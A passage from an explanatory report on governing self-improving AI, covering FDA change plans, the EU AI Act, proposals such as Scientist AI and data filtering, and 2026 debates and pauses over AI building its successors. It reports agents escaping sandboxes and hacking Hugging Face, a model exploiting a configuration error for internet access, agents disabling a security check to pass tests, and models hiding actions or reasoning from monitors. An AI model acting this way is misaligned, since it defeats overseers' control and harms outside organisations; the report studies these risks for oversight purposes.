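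This test always compares the new version with the original device, so small losses can't add up unnoticed from release to release.

In another scenario, the manufacturer retrains the same model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's approved uses, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

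A change listed in a plan can also fall outside it if the maker doesn't follow the plan's protocol. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a retraining listed in its plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. This change also needs a new application.

The intensive-care example also shows a weakness that the FDA does not discuss. Retraining gave the model an ability that nobody had planned, and the tests in the plan did not check for it. The manufacturer noticed this ability and had a commercial reason to report it, but a harmful side effect that left sensitivity and false alarms unchanged could reach patients unnoticed.

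*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers retrained the device and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. People started the update, tested it and decided to release it, so this example shows how a plan works for retraining but not for a device that learns by itself.

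### Few plans and no known continuous learners

Most manufacturers don't use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for only 43 (5.4%), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of those plans, they found all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users. They see the low use as a missed opportunity but could not identify what holds manufacturers back.

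The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. Devices on the market are generally locked, and no authorised device appears to learn continuously in use. The FDA is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers limit these updates. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that such a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

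A locked device's performance can still change, because patients, equipment and medical practice change around it. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. If a device's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85% over a year, the database might not show it. A self-learning device could adapt to changes in patients, equipment and practice, but it could also decline unnoticed, so both kinds of device need regular measurement.

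### Devices with too many possible answers to test

Unlike the intensive-care device, which gives a narrow range of outputs, a chatbot that advises patients can receive almost any question and give almost any answer. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on such devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual tests on a representative sample.

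The FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on, for example, medical knowledge, recognition of emergencies and awareness of its own uncertainty. The manufacturer would then check its performance in more realistic conditions, sometimes with real patients. The same tests could be repeated after a change, and a change plan would be one way to arrange this. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the details.

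The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before approval measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring devices that change. But monitoring detects a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and Innolitics's potential clients would save money on studies. Accepting more uncertainty seems safest where errors do little harm and show up quickly.

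A device can also change without its manufacturer doing anything. Many of these products rely on another company's language model, and that company may update it. According to Covington, the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics has suggested running a set of tests every night, which would cut the detection delay to about a day, though only for faults the tests measure.

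### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many industries. It defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means a locked system can count too. The Act imposes its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system might rank one group of applicants too low. Employers then interview fewer of them, so the next round of data contains fewer successful employees from that group, and the retrained system can rank the group too low again. As with the news site described earlier, the system's predictions may look accurate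 on data it has helped to produce. To find the bias, a developer needs information about applicants whose outcomes the system did not influence, but the Article does not prescribe a method.

Article 43(4) takes an approach similar to the FDA's plans. Before release, a high-risk system must go through a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, however, changes do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment.

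*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. A vague entry such as "retraining on new data to improve accuracy" could cover almost any update. This matters most for the many high-risk systems that their developers assess themselves, because no outside body has to question the entry before release. The FDA's plan is the most developed model for how much detail to require.

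Once a high-risk system is released, Article 72 requires its developer to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents. This monitoring could catch a gradual decline that incident reports alone would miss. Neither duty is in force yet for most systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in July had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Evidence on how well Article 43(4) works is therefore some years away.

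### General-purpose models, on sale and inside the company

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers don't need a regulator's approval to release or update a model, but they must keep its technical documentation up to date. If a model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under these rules, a developer could still have released an update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 without prior approval.

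The Act is less clear about a model that a company uses only internally, for instance to help build its successor. Most of the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act excludes research and development before that point. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers can therefore argue either way about whether the duties cover a powerful model that never leaves the company. Rules that mostly take effect at release are poorly suited to self-improvement inside a laboratory, where several generations of models could influence one another before any of them is released.

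### Weapons that learn in use

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether the weapon will distinguish soldiers from civilians, and earlier tests are a poor guide if the weapon has since changed how it identifies targets. The Red Cross position would therefore rule out most weapons that learn during use, but it could permit a locked weapon with predictable effects. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. As of October 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty, and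 a group of government experts was due to report on its possible elements at a conference in November.

### Approving changes that a system devises itself

A manufacturer with a change plan knows what it intends to change, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents generate their own changes, so nobody could list those changes in an application beforehand.

Approving changes in advance may require less foresight than this suggests. The intensive-care device's manufacturer can't predict which weights retraining will change or by how much. The FDA approves a kind of change, a procedure for making it and a test of the result. It could approve a self-modifying agent on similar terms. The plan might let the agent edit its own code but not the language model's weights, the tests or the sandbox, and require every version to match the original on tests that the agent can't see. Zhang, Zhao and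 colleagues already imposed several of these limits on Hyperagents. The FDA's idea of testing a device's competencies would require even less foresight, because it depends more on what the device can do than on how it was changed.

Testers also use the list of permitted changes to decide what to test. Retraining a device to give fewer false alarms might make it miss emergencies, so the plan requires tests for both. If the plan instead permits any change to an agent's code, testers have to guess which side effects to look for. A regulator that used only Roesner and Kohno's clean benchmark would have passed the agents that had learned to turn off a security check.

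A fixed test also becomes less reliable when a system makes many attempts. Suppose the test wrongly passes a useless change 2.5% of the time. If the results are independent, a manufacturer that tries two useless changes has about a 5% chance of getting at least one through, and a system that tries 100 has a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). A stricter threshold can bring the risk back down to 2.5%, but the test would then need about 2.4 times as many cases to keep an 80% chance of recognising a real improvement of the same size. That is practical for software tests, though perhaps not for tests that need new patients. A stricter threshold and more cases also don't help if the system can infer what the test contains from its scores, so the regulator would have to limit the feedback or keep replacing the test cases.

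For recursive systems, review conflicts with speed. A system that rewrites its improvement procedure is in effect changing its plan, which would generally require a new application under the FDA's approach. That requirement keeps people in charge of *U*, but Hyperagents could revise its procedure many times during a single experiment. If every revision had to wait for a regulator, a company would lose most of the benefit of automating the work. It would also have a reason to do that work internally, where rules that apply only when a product is sold may not cover it.

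Regulators could probably give advance approval to a system that devises its own changes for a narrow task, as long as independent tests measure nearly everything that matters and the system can't influence them. An intensive-care device that chose its own training data might meet these conditions. They are much harder to meet for an AI system that researches and builds general-purpose models, because nobody has a fixed test for everything such a model might do.

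## Proposals to keep learning separate from acting in the world

Regulators can't easily approve changes to a system in advance if the system devises them itself. Several researchers would instead restrict how a system can learn. Their proposals differ in where they break the link between a system's actions and its later updates.

### Requiring a person for every improvement

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that open-loop AI is less dangerous than closed-loop AI. An open-loop machine that makes paperclips can't learn to make more, so a person has to improve it and can first consider whether a better paperclip machine is a good idea. A closed-loop machine with suitable circuits can improve without anyone making that judgement. The post compares this to nuclear weapons, where a device that retaliates automatically is more dangerous than one that waits for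 a human decision.

The post therefore suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems that have no person in the loop, and especially on AI that improves itself or trains other AI. It estimates that this would make us perhaps 20% safer, but gives no calculation. The moratorium makes more sense if it covers only systems that learn, since otherwise it would apply to thermostats.

The post lists five weaknesses in its own proposal:

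- No physical system is completely open-loop, because its outputs affect the world that its inputs come from.
- Two open-loop systems can form a closed one. Suppose one model writes advertisements from a brief, and another writes briefs from sales figures. Once a company connects them, each advertisement affects the sales that determine the next brief.
- A system can be open at one level and closed at another, like a chatbot whose weights are fixed but whose stored memories change its answers.
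- A closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it was too capable to control.
- People will keep improving open-loop systems, so a system and its developers together form a closed loop, which could still produce something dangerous.

The GPT-4o update is an example of the last weakness, because OpenAI's staff had a chance to judge the new version before release and made the wrong decision. Requiring a person to approve each update doesn't ensure that the person understands it. At Cursor's pace of one version every few hours, approval could easily become a formality.

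In the comments, one reader pointed out that factories have used closed-loop controllers, some with neural networks, since the mid-1990s. Such a controller predicts the effects of possible adjustments, makes the best one, and measures the result. Engineers limit the size, direction and speed of its adjustments. They might let it change a furnace's temperature by at most 2 degrees an hour, and only between 840 and 860 degrees. If the furnace starts at 850, a faulty controller would take at least five hours to reach either limit and couldn't go past it.

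These limits are a good alternative to a ban when engineers can measure the quantity that matters. Such a quantity is harder to find for a language model. A developer can restrict how far an update shifts the model's answers on average, but a small average change could hide a large change for a few users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Another commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it achieves safety by crippling the system's capabilities. The post's author agreed that it would reduce capabilities, but thought a government might accept this to make people marginally safer. The author also suggested a weaker policy of minimising the feedback that AI systems can respond to. This seems easier to apply than a ban, since few systems are completely open or closed.

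### Developing systems apart from their use

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that AI can improve rapidly without any deployed system modifying itself. In his model, *comprehensive AI services*, many specialised systems do particular jobs, including parts of AI research. Together they can build better systems, including better research tools, while people decide what to develop. Drexler argues for this model over the common picture of superintelligence as a single agent that rewrites its own mind.

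Drexler uses language translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. Developers could use many AI tools to design, train and test a better translator, but the translator they released would only translate. Deployed systems can still supply data for later versions, as fleets of self-driving vehicles do.

This has turned out to describe how large developers work quite well, but it is less clear that the arrangement makes recursive improvement safe. Drexler says it would reduce the problems of controlling AI agents but not solve them. He warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents or addictive products, and that researchers still need to learn how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in a network of services.

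He also argues that human oversight need not slow AI research, because people can guide and monitor the research without taking part in every step. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents gives this some support, but the monitoring keeps up with the agents mainly because software does almost all of it, so people see only a small part of the research.

Development isn't always isolated from the world either. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that leading models have escaped from their sandboxes during tests and hacked into other organisations. Models can do harm without being released, so the separation protects outsiders only if developers build and test models in a secure environment.

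Cursor's Tab fits Drexler's description because each version's weights are fixed while programmers use it, but a new version comes out every two hours, which leaves people little time to guide its development. Separating development from use helps oversight more when there is a minimum interval between versions.

### An AI that predicts but has no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only estimate probabilities.

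It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory and *L*(*T*) the theory's length in bits, the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* is

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

The second formula gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. Suppose two theories fit equally well but one is slightly longer, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The shorter theory gives a 1% chance that a new chemical is harmful, and the longer one gives 40%. The Scientist AI would report the weighted average, 14%, while a system that kept only the best theory would report 1%. No computer could add up all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the answer.

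The Scientist AI's training differs from a chatbot's in two main ways. First, it learns to distinguish "someone wrote that the chemical is safe" from "the chemical is safe", so that it explains what people say without imitating them. Second, it trains on a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it for what happens after it answers. A user's thumbs-up could never become a training signal, which removes the pressure that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. The system also keeps no memory between questions.

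Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could still help with experiments by proposing those most likely to distinguish between competing theories. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data for later training, so the system would still learn from experiments without running them itself.

### The safety argument and its assumptions

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this kind of training *consequence-invariant* because the effects of the system's answers are not used to train it or to select later versions. A company would break the condition on selection if it built several predictors and kept the one whose users were happiest.

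The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden aims. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They argue that few of the possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training would favour those few. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that such patterns are rare. In a neural network, one mistaken belief can distort the answers to many related questions, so the errors may not be independent. The researchers propose experiments to test their assumptions but have not yet reported results.

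The design also includes a *guardrail* that withholds an answer if giving it would multiply the odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer. For example, if answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%, the odds would rise about fivefold, so a guardrail that permitted only a doubling would withhold the answer. The predictor estimates these odds, so if it underestimates a danger, the guardrail will probably miss it too.

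The proof covers only hidden aims in the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this objection in 2025 and were particularly concerned about questions with several self-fulfilling answers. For example, a bank might have a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. A public forecast of 5% would keep them calm, and a forecast of 90% would start the rush. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one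 the system should give.

They propose asking how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. If customers would otherwise stay calm, the only answer is 5%, so the system can't choose between futures. But such answers can be wrong once people see them. If a forecast of a traffic jam persuades thousands of drivers to take another road, the jam may never happen. The probability may also be undefined if the hypothetical situation contradicts what the system has learned. A second copy of the Scientist AI could check whether releasing an answer would do harm, but the answers it let through would still influence people.

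The influence can also return through later training data. If thousands of people act on the system's forecasts, records of what they did may end up in the data for its successor. Consequence-invariance removes the reward for steering people but not this loop, so the successor could still learn from a world its predecessor had changed, as in the earlier news site example.

Someone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent quite easily. A program could ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this would require laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards.

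### What exists by late 2026

By late November 2026, LawZero had published papers on the approach but appeared not to have released a Scientist AI model. The 2026 paper listed requirements for one important component, the method for separating claims from facts in the training data, but did not include a finished algorithm. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use them initially to check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block harmful ones.

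That first job is demanding because Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail should be at least as capable as the system it guards. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, partly for computing infrastructure. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said his organisation had moved towards shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. It now hopes to demonstrate a training method that doesn't routinely lead to reward hacking.

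### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers can also restrict what information reaches a system. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a language model's training data keeps the model ignorant of it. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons and used harmless exam questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

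Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes any it flags as being about the dangerous subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

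The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. On questions the models couldn't answer by comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

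The filtered models also resisted retraining on the forbidden subject for 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other proposals, although the models were small and the tests were multiple-choice. It is most relevant to a model whose weights stay fixed. If a self-learning product trained on 3 billion tokens in each cycle, and 1% of them concerned the forbidden subject, then after ten cycles it would have trained on as much text about the subject as the models in the longest retraining test. Nobody has tested beyond that amount, so the developer would need to filter the new data too.

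Web search is a more immediate problem. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did. So a system with access to the web may not need the knowledge in its weights. Another safeguard, *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, did stop models from using the passages. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passages.

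Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and sometimes found that the models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be rude. Tice and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, since removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, though less than adding good examples did.

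### Avoiding detailed models of people

An older proposal, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), would leave out far more. In it, the safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for developing advanced AI without detailed models of humans where possible. One of their main reasons was that such models make the system's work harder to check.

They imagined an AI that designs a city's transport system. If the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing, reviewers' approval is good evidence that the design works. If it has a detailed model of the reviewers, it may have found a design that appeals to them but works badly.

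Suppose half of all proposed designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system can tailor its designs to appeal to reviewers, and they approve 60% of the bad ones as a result, the chance falls to 60%.

Williams and colleagues' experiment supports the concern, because a model that couldn't tell users apart could not have singled out the exploitable ones.

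This approach is difficult because almost all text contains information about the people who wrote it, and many useful tasks require some understanding of what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised both problems. The approach is most practical for systems that prove theorems or design materials, and it would rule out most chatbots.

It also conflicts with the other proposals. Drexler wants AI systems to predict what people would approve of, so they can avoid actions people would object to. The Scientist AI would have to understand liars in order to tell their claims from facts. Both uses seem reasonable, but people would then need checks that don't depend only on their own approval, such as measurements of how well the transport system runs.

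### What each proposal gives up

| Proposal | What it cuts | Main cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Require a person for every improvement | The automatic step from results to an update | Improvement has to wait for people |
| Separate development from use | Learning by the deployed system itself | The system can't adapt by itself to a new user or place |
| Scientist AI | The influence of an answer's consequences on training | The system can't act or learn by trial and error |
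| Data filtering | Selected knowledge before training | The system lacks that knowledge for harmless uses too |
| Avoid human models | Information about people | The system is poor at conversation and personal advice |

Researchers have measured the effect on performance only for filtering, using standard tests on fairly weak models. How much performance would be lost with the Scientist AI depends partly on whether Silver and Sutton are right that future systems will have to learn mainly from their own actions.

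Most of these separations are easy to undo. A customer can add memory to a fixed model, connect a filtered model to a search engine, or write a program that turns a predictor into an agent. A restriction on the model alone will therefore miss many of the loops people build around it. To catch these, regulators and companies would have to examine the whole system as people use it.

How much a required human review slows a learning loop depends heavily on how fast the loop would otherwise run. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) wants AI systems to learn from slow and expensive experiments, with scientists choosing which ones to carry out. An hour of human review would add only 5% to a 20-hour incubation like those at Ginkgo, but 50% to a two-hour cycle like Tab's. Requiring review would therefore hurt companies with the fastest loops the most, and people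 also have the least time to examine those companies' updates.

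## Whether and when to let AI build its successors

The proposals to keep learning separate from acting mostly assume that developers will continue building more capable systems. In the second half of 2026, the companies began to argue publicly about whether to let those systems build their own successors. Even some opponents of a slowdown accept that people should keep control of the process. The dispute is over how close to full automation anyone should go, how fast, and who else has to agree first.

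### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think nobody should start letting AI build its successors. The law professor Peter Salib sets out the three premises of the usual argument for this view in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). First, a very capable system can have any goal, including one that no person would choose. Second, a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, which can bring it into conflict with people. Third, nobody knows how to make sure that a system has the goals its developers intended. Self-improvement increases the danger because a misaligned system that is too weak to do much harm could build successors that are strong enough to do so.

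Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants developers to stop. He compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who would still be in danger at 50 km/h. The comparison depends on how thick the fog is, because a driver who can see 20 metres ahead can brake in time at a low speed. So the disagreement is partly about whether developers would recognise the danger before they reached it.

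Others would let AI build its successors once certain conditions hold, but it is hard to agree on the conditions. In October 2026 a working group tried to list them at an event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI. Conitzer, who took part, reports that one person withdrew because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The rest filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, which included fixing weaknesses in computer security, gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI, and making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

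Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Self-improvement might produce a stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, or AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. It might also produce AI whose thinking is so foreign that asking people for feedback would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help in a mostly digital future but do little about AI that nobody understands. Conitzer would want a clearer idea of which outcome to expect before anyone starts the self-improvement process.

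In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues for proceeding while strengthening safeguards, and slowing down when confidence in them falls short. His strongest reason for continuing is that people will need powerful, aligned models to secure infrastructure and stop hostile AI agents. He also points out that safety methods have tended to come from general progress in AI. For example, researchers could not monitor models' written reasoning until they had models that reasoned in writing.

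This monitoring is OpenAI's main way of checking whether its safety training works, and Pachocki says it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If companies apply his position strictly, it gives them a reason to slow down soon.

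Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option of a joint slowdown or temporary pause. It expected to take part if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. More time would help safety research and society catch up, but if only the careful companies stopped, the least cautious ones could overtake them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and is not fixed in advance, so a company at the front can reduce the risk by setting a good example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a company also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's example does not make up for this because its own standards are far too low.

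Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, comes closest to saying that no general slowdown is needed. It would outlaw handing control of AI development to AI, but considers this a narrow risk, noting that developers have long used AI to improve AI. It warns that treating all such use as dangerous could block medical progress and ignore the harm to economic growth and national security. This is a fair objection to very broad rules, but people could also lose control while still formally approving every step. Conitzer doubts that many judges would overrule an opaque program that labels a defendant "high-risk", and he expects it to be harder still to overrule a superhuman AI that argues that its successor is safe.

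### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in tests and training reached outside systems without permission. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. This was nine days after the attack began, whereas OpenAI had taken three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery.

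*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised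 activity by its agents.

Outside reviewers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. It had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the delay had helped the company find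 and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Earlier that month METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous rate. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) says that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In the takeoff he imagines, which needs six more generations of Claude, the waits would add 84 days in total under Anthropic's rule and 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

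Burtsev's formula for the fastest possible growth is another way to judge the waiting period. The table assumes a reproduction number of 1.5 and adds the whole wait to the delay before an improvement speeds up research.

| Delay without a waiting period | Shortest doubling time | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.3 months | 11.0 months | 15.3 months |
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 2.5 months | 6.8 months |

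So the rule does little when development is slow but could matter a lot when it is very fast. However, it has a large gap, because during the wait the previous model can go on doing research and agents can keep improving the prompts, tools and code around it.

OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the same day. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before it crosses each threshold. They also want common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to rivals.

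The proposals have critics outside the safety community too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that a legal speed limit relies too heavily on the regulator and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes him, adds that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned in September that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

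### A game between two developers

People often describe this competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by proceeding whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer uses a simple model to find out when that description is right. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1. Each process that anyone starts causes expected damage *r* to both developers. These are one developer's payoffs if the risks add up:

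| Who starts | Payoff | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only this developer | 1 − *r* | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only the other | −*r* | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting changes a developer's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, from 0 to 1 − *r* if the other abstains and from −*r* to 1 − 2*r* if the other starts. So each developer does better by starting whenever *r* is below 1. But when *r* is above 1/2, 1 − 2*r* is negative, and both would prefer that neither had started. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both gain from going ahead, and above 1, even a developer that cares only about itself does better by abstaining.

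The risks might not add up, for example if self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does. A second process then makes no difference to the danger:

| Who starts | Payoff | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − *r* | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only this developer | 1 − *r* | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only the other | −*r* | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer whose rival has started now always gains 1 by starting too, since it faces the full risk anyway. If the rival abstains, the developer gains 1 − *r* by starting, which is a loss when *r* exceeds 1. In that case, both abstaining and both starting are stable outcomes, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one insists on lighting candles, the other may as well light some too, although both would be safer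 if neither did.

He thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. If a second process adds a fraction *k* of the first one's risk, a developer that starts gains 1 − *r* if its rival abstains and 1 − *kr* if its rival also starts. With *k* at 1/2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and it has two stable outcomes when *r* is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, each developer does better to abstain whatever the other does.

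Because *r* is the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss, it can be large even if disaster is unlikely. For a developer that considers the loss 100 times as large as the benefit, a 1% chance is enough to make *r* equal 1. Two developers could easily disagree about whether *r* is above or below 1, and the model leaves this out. In the flammable house, one developer that believes *r* is below 1 will start regardless, which gives its more worried rival a reason to follow.

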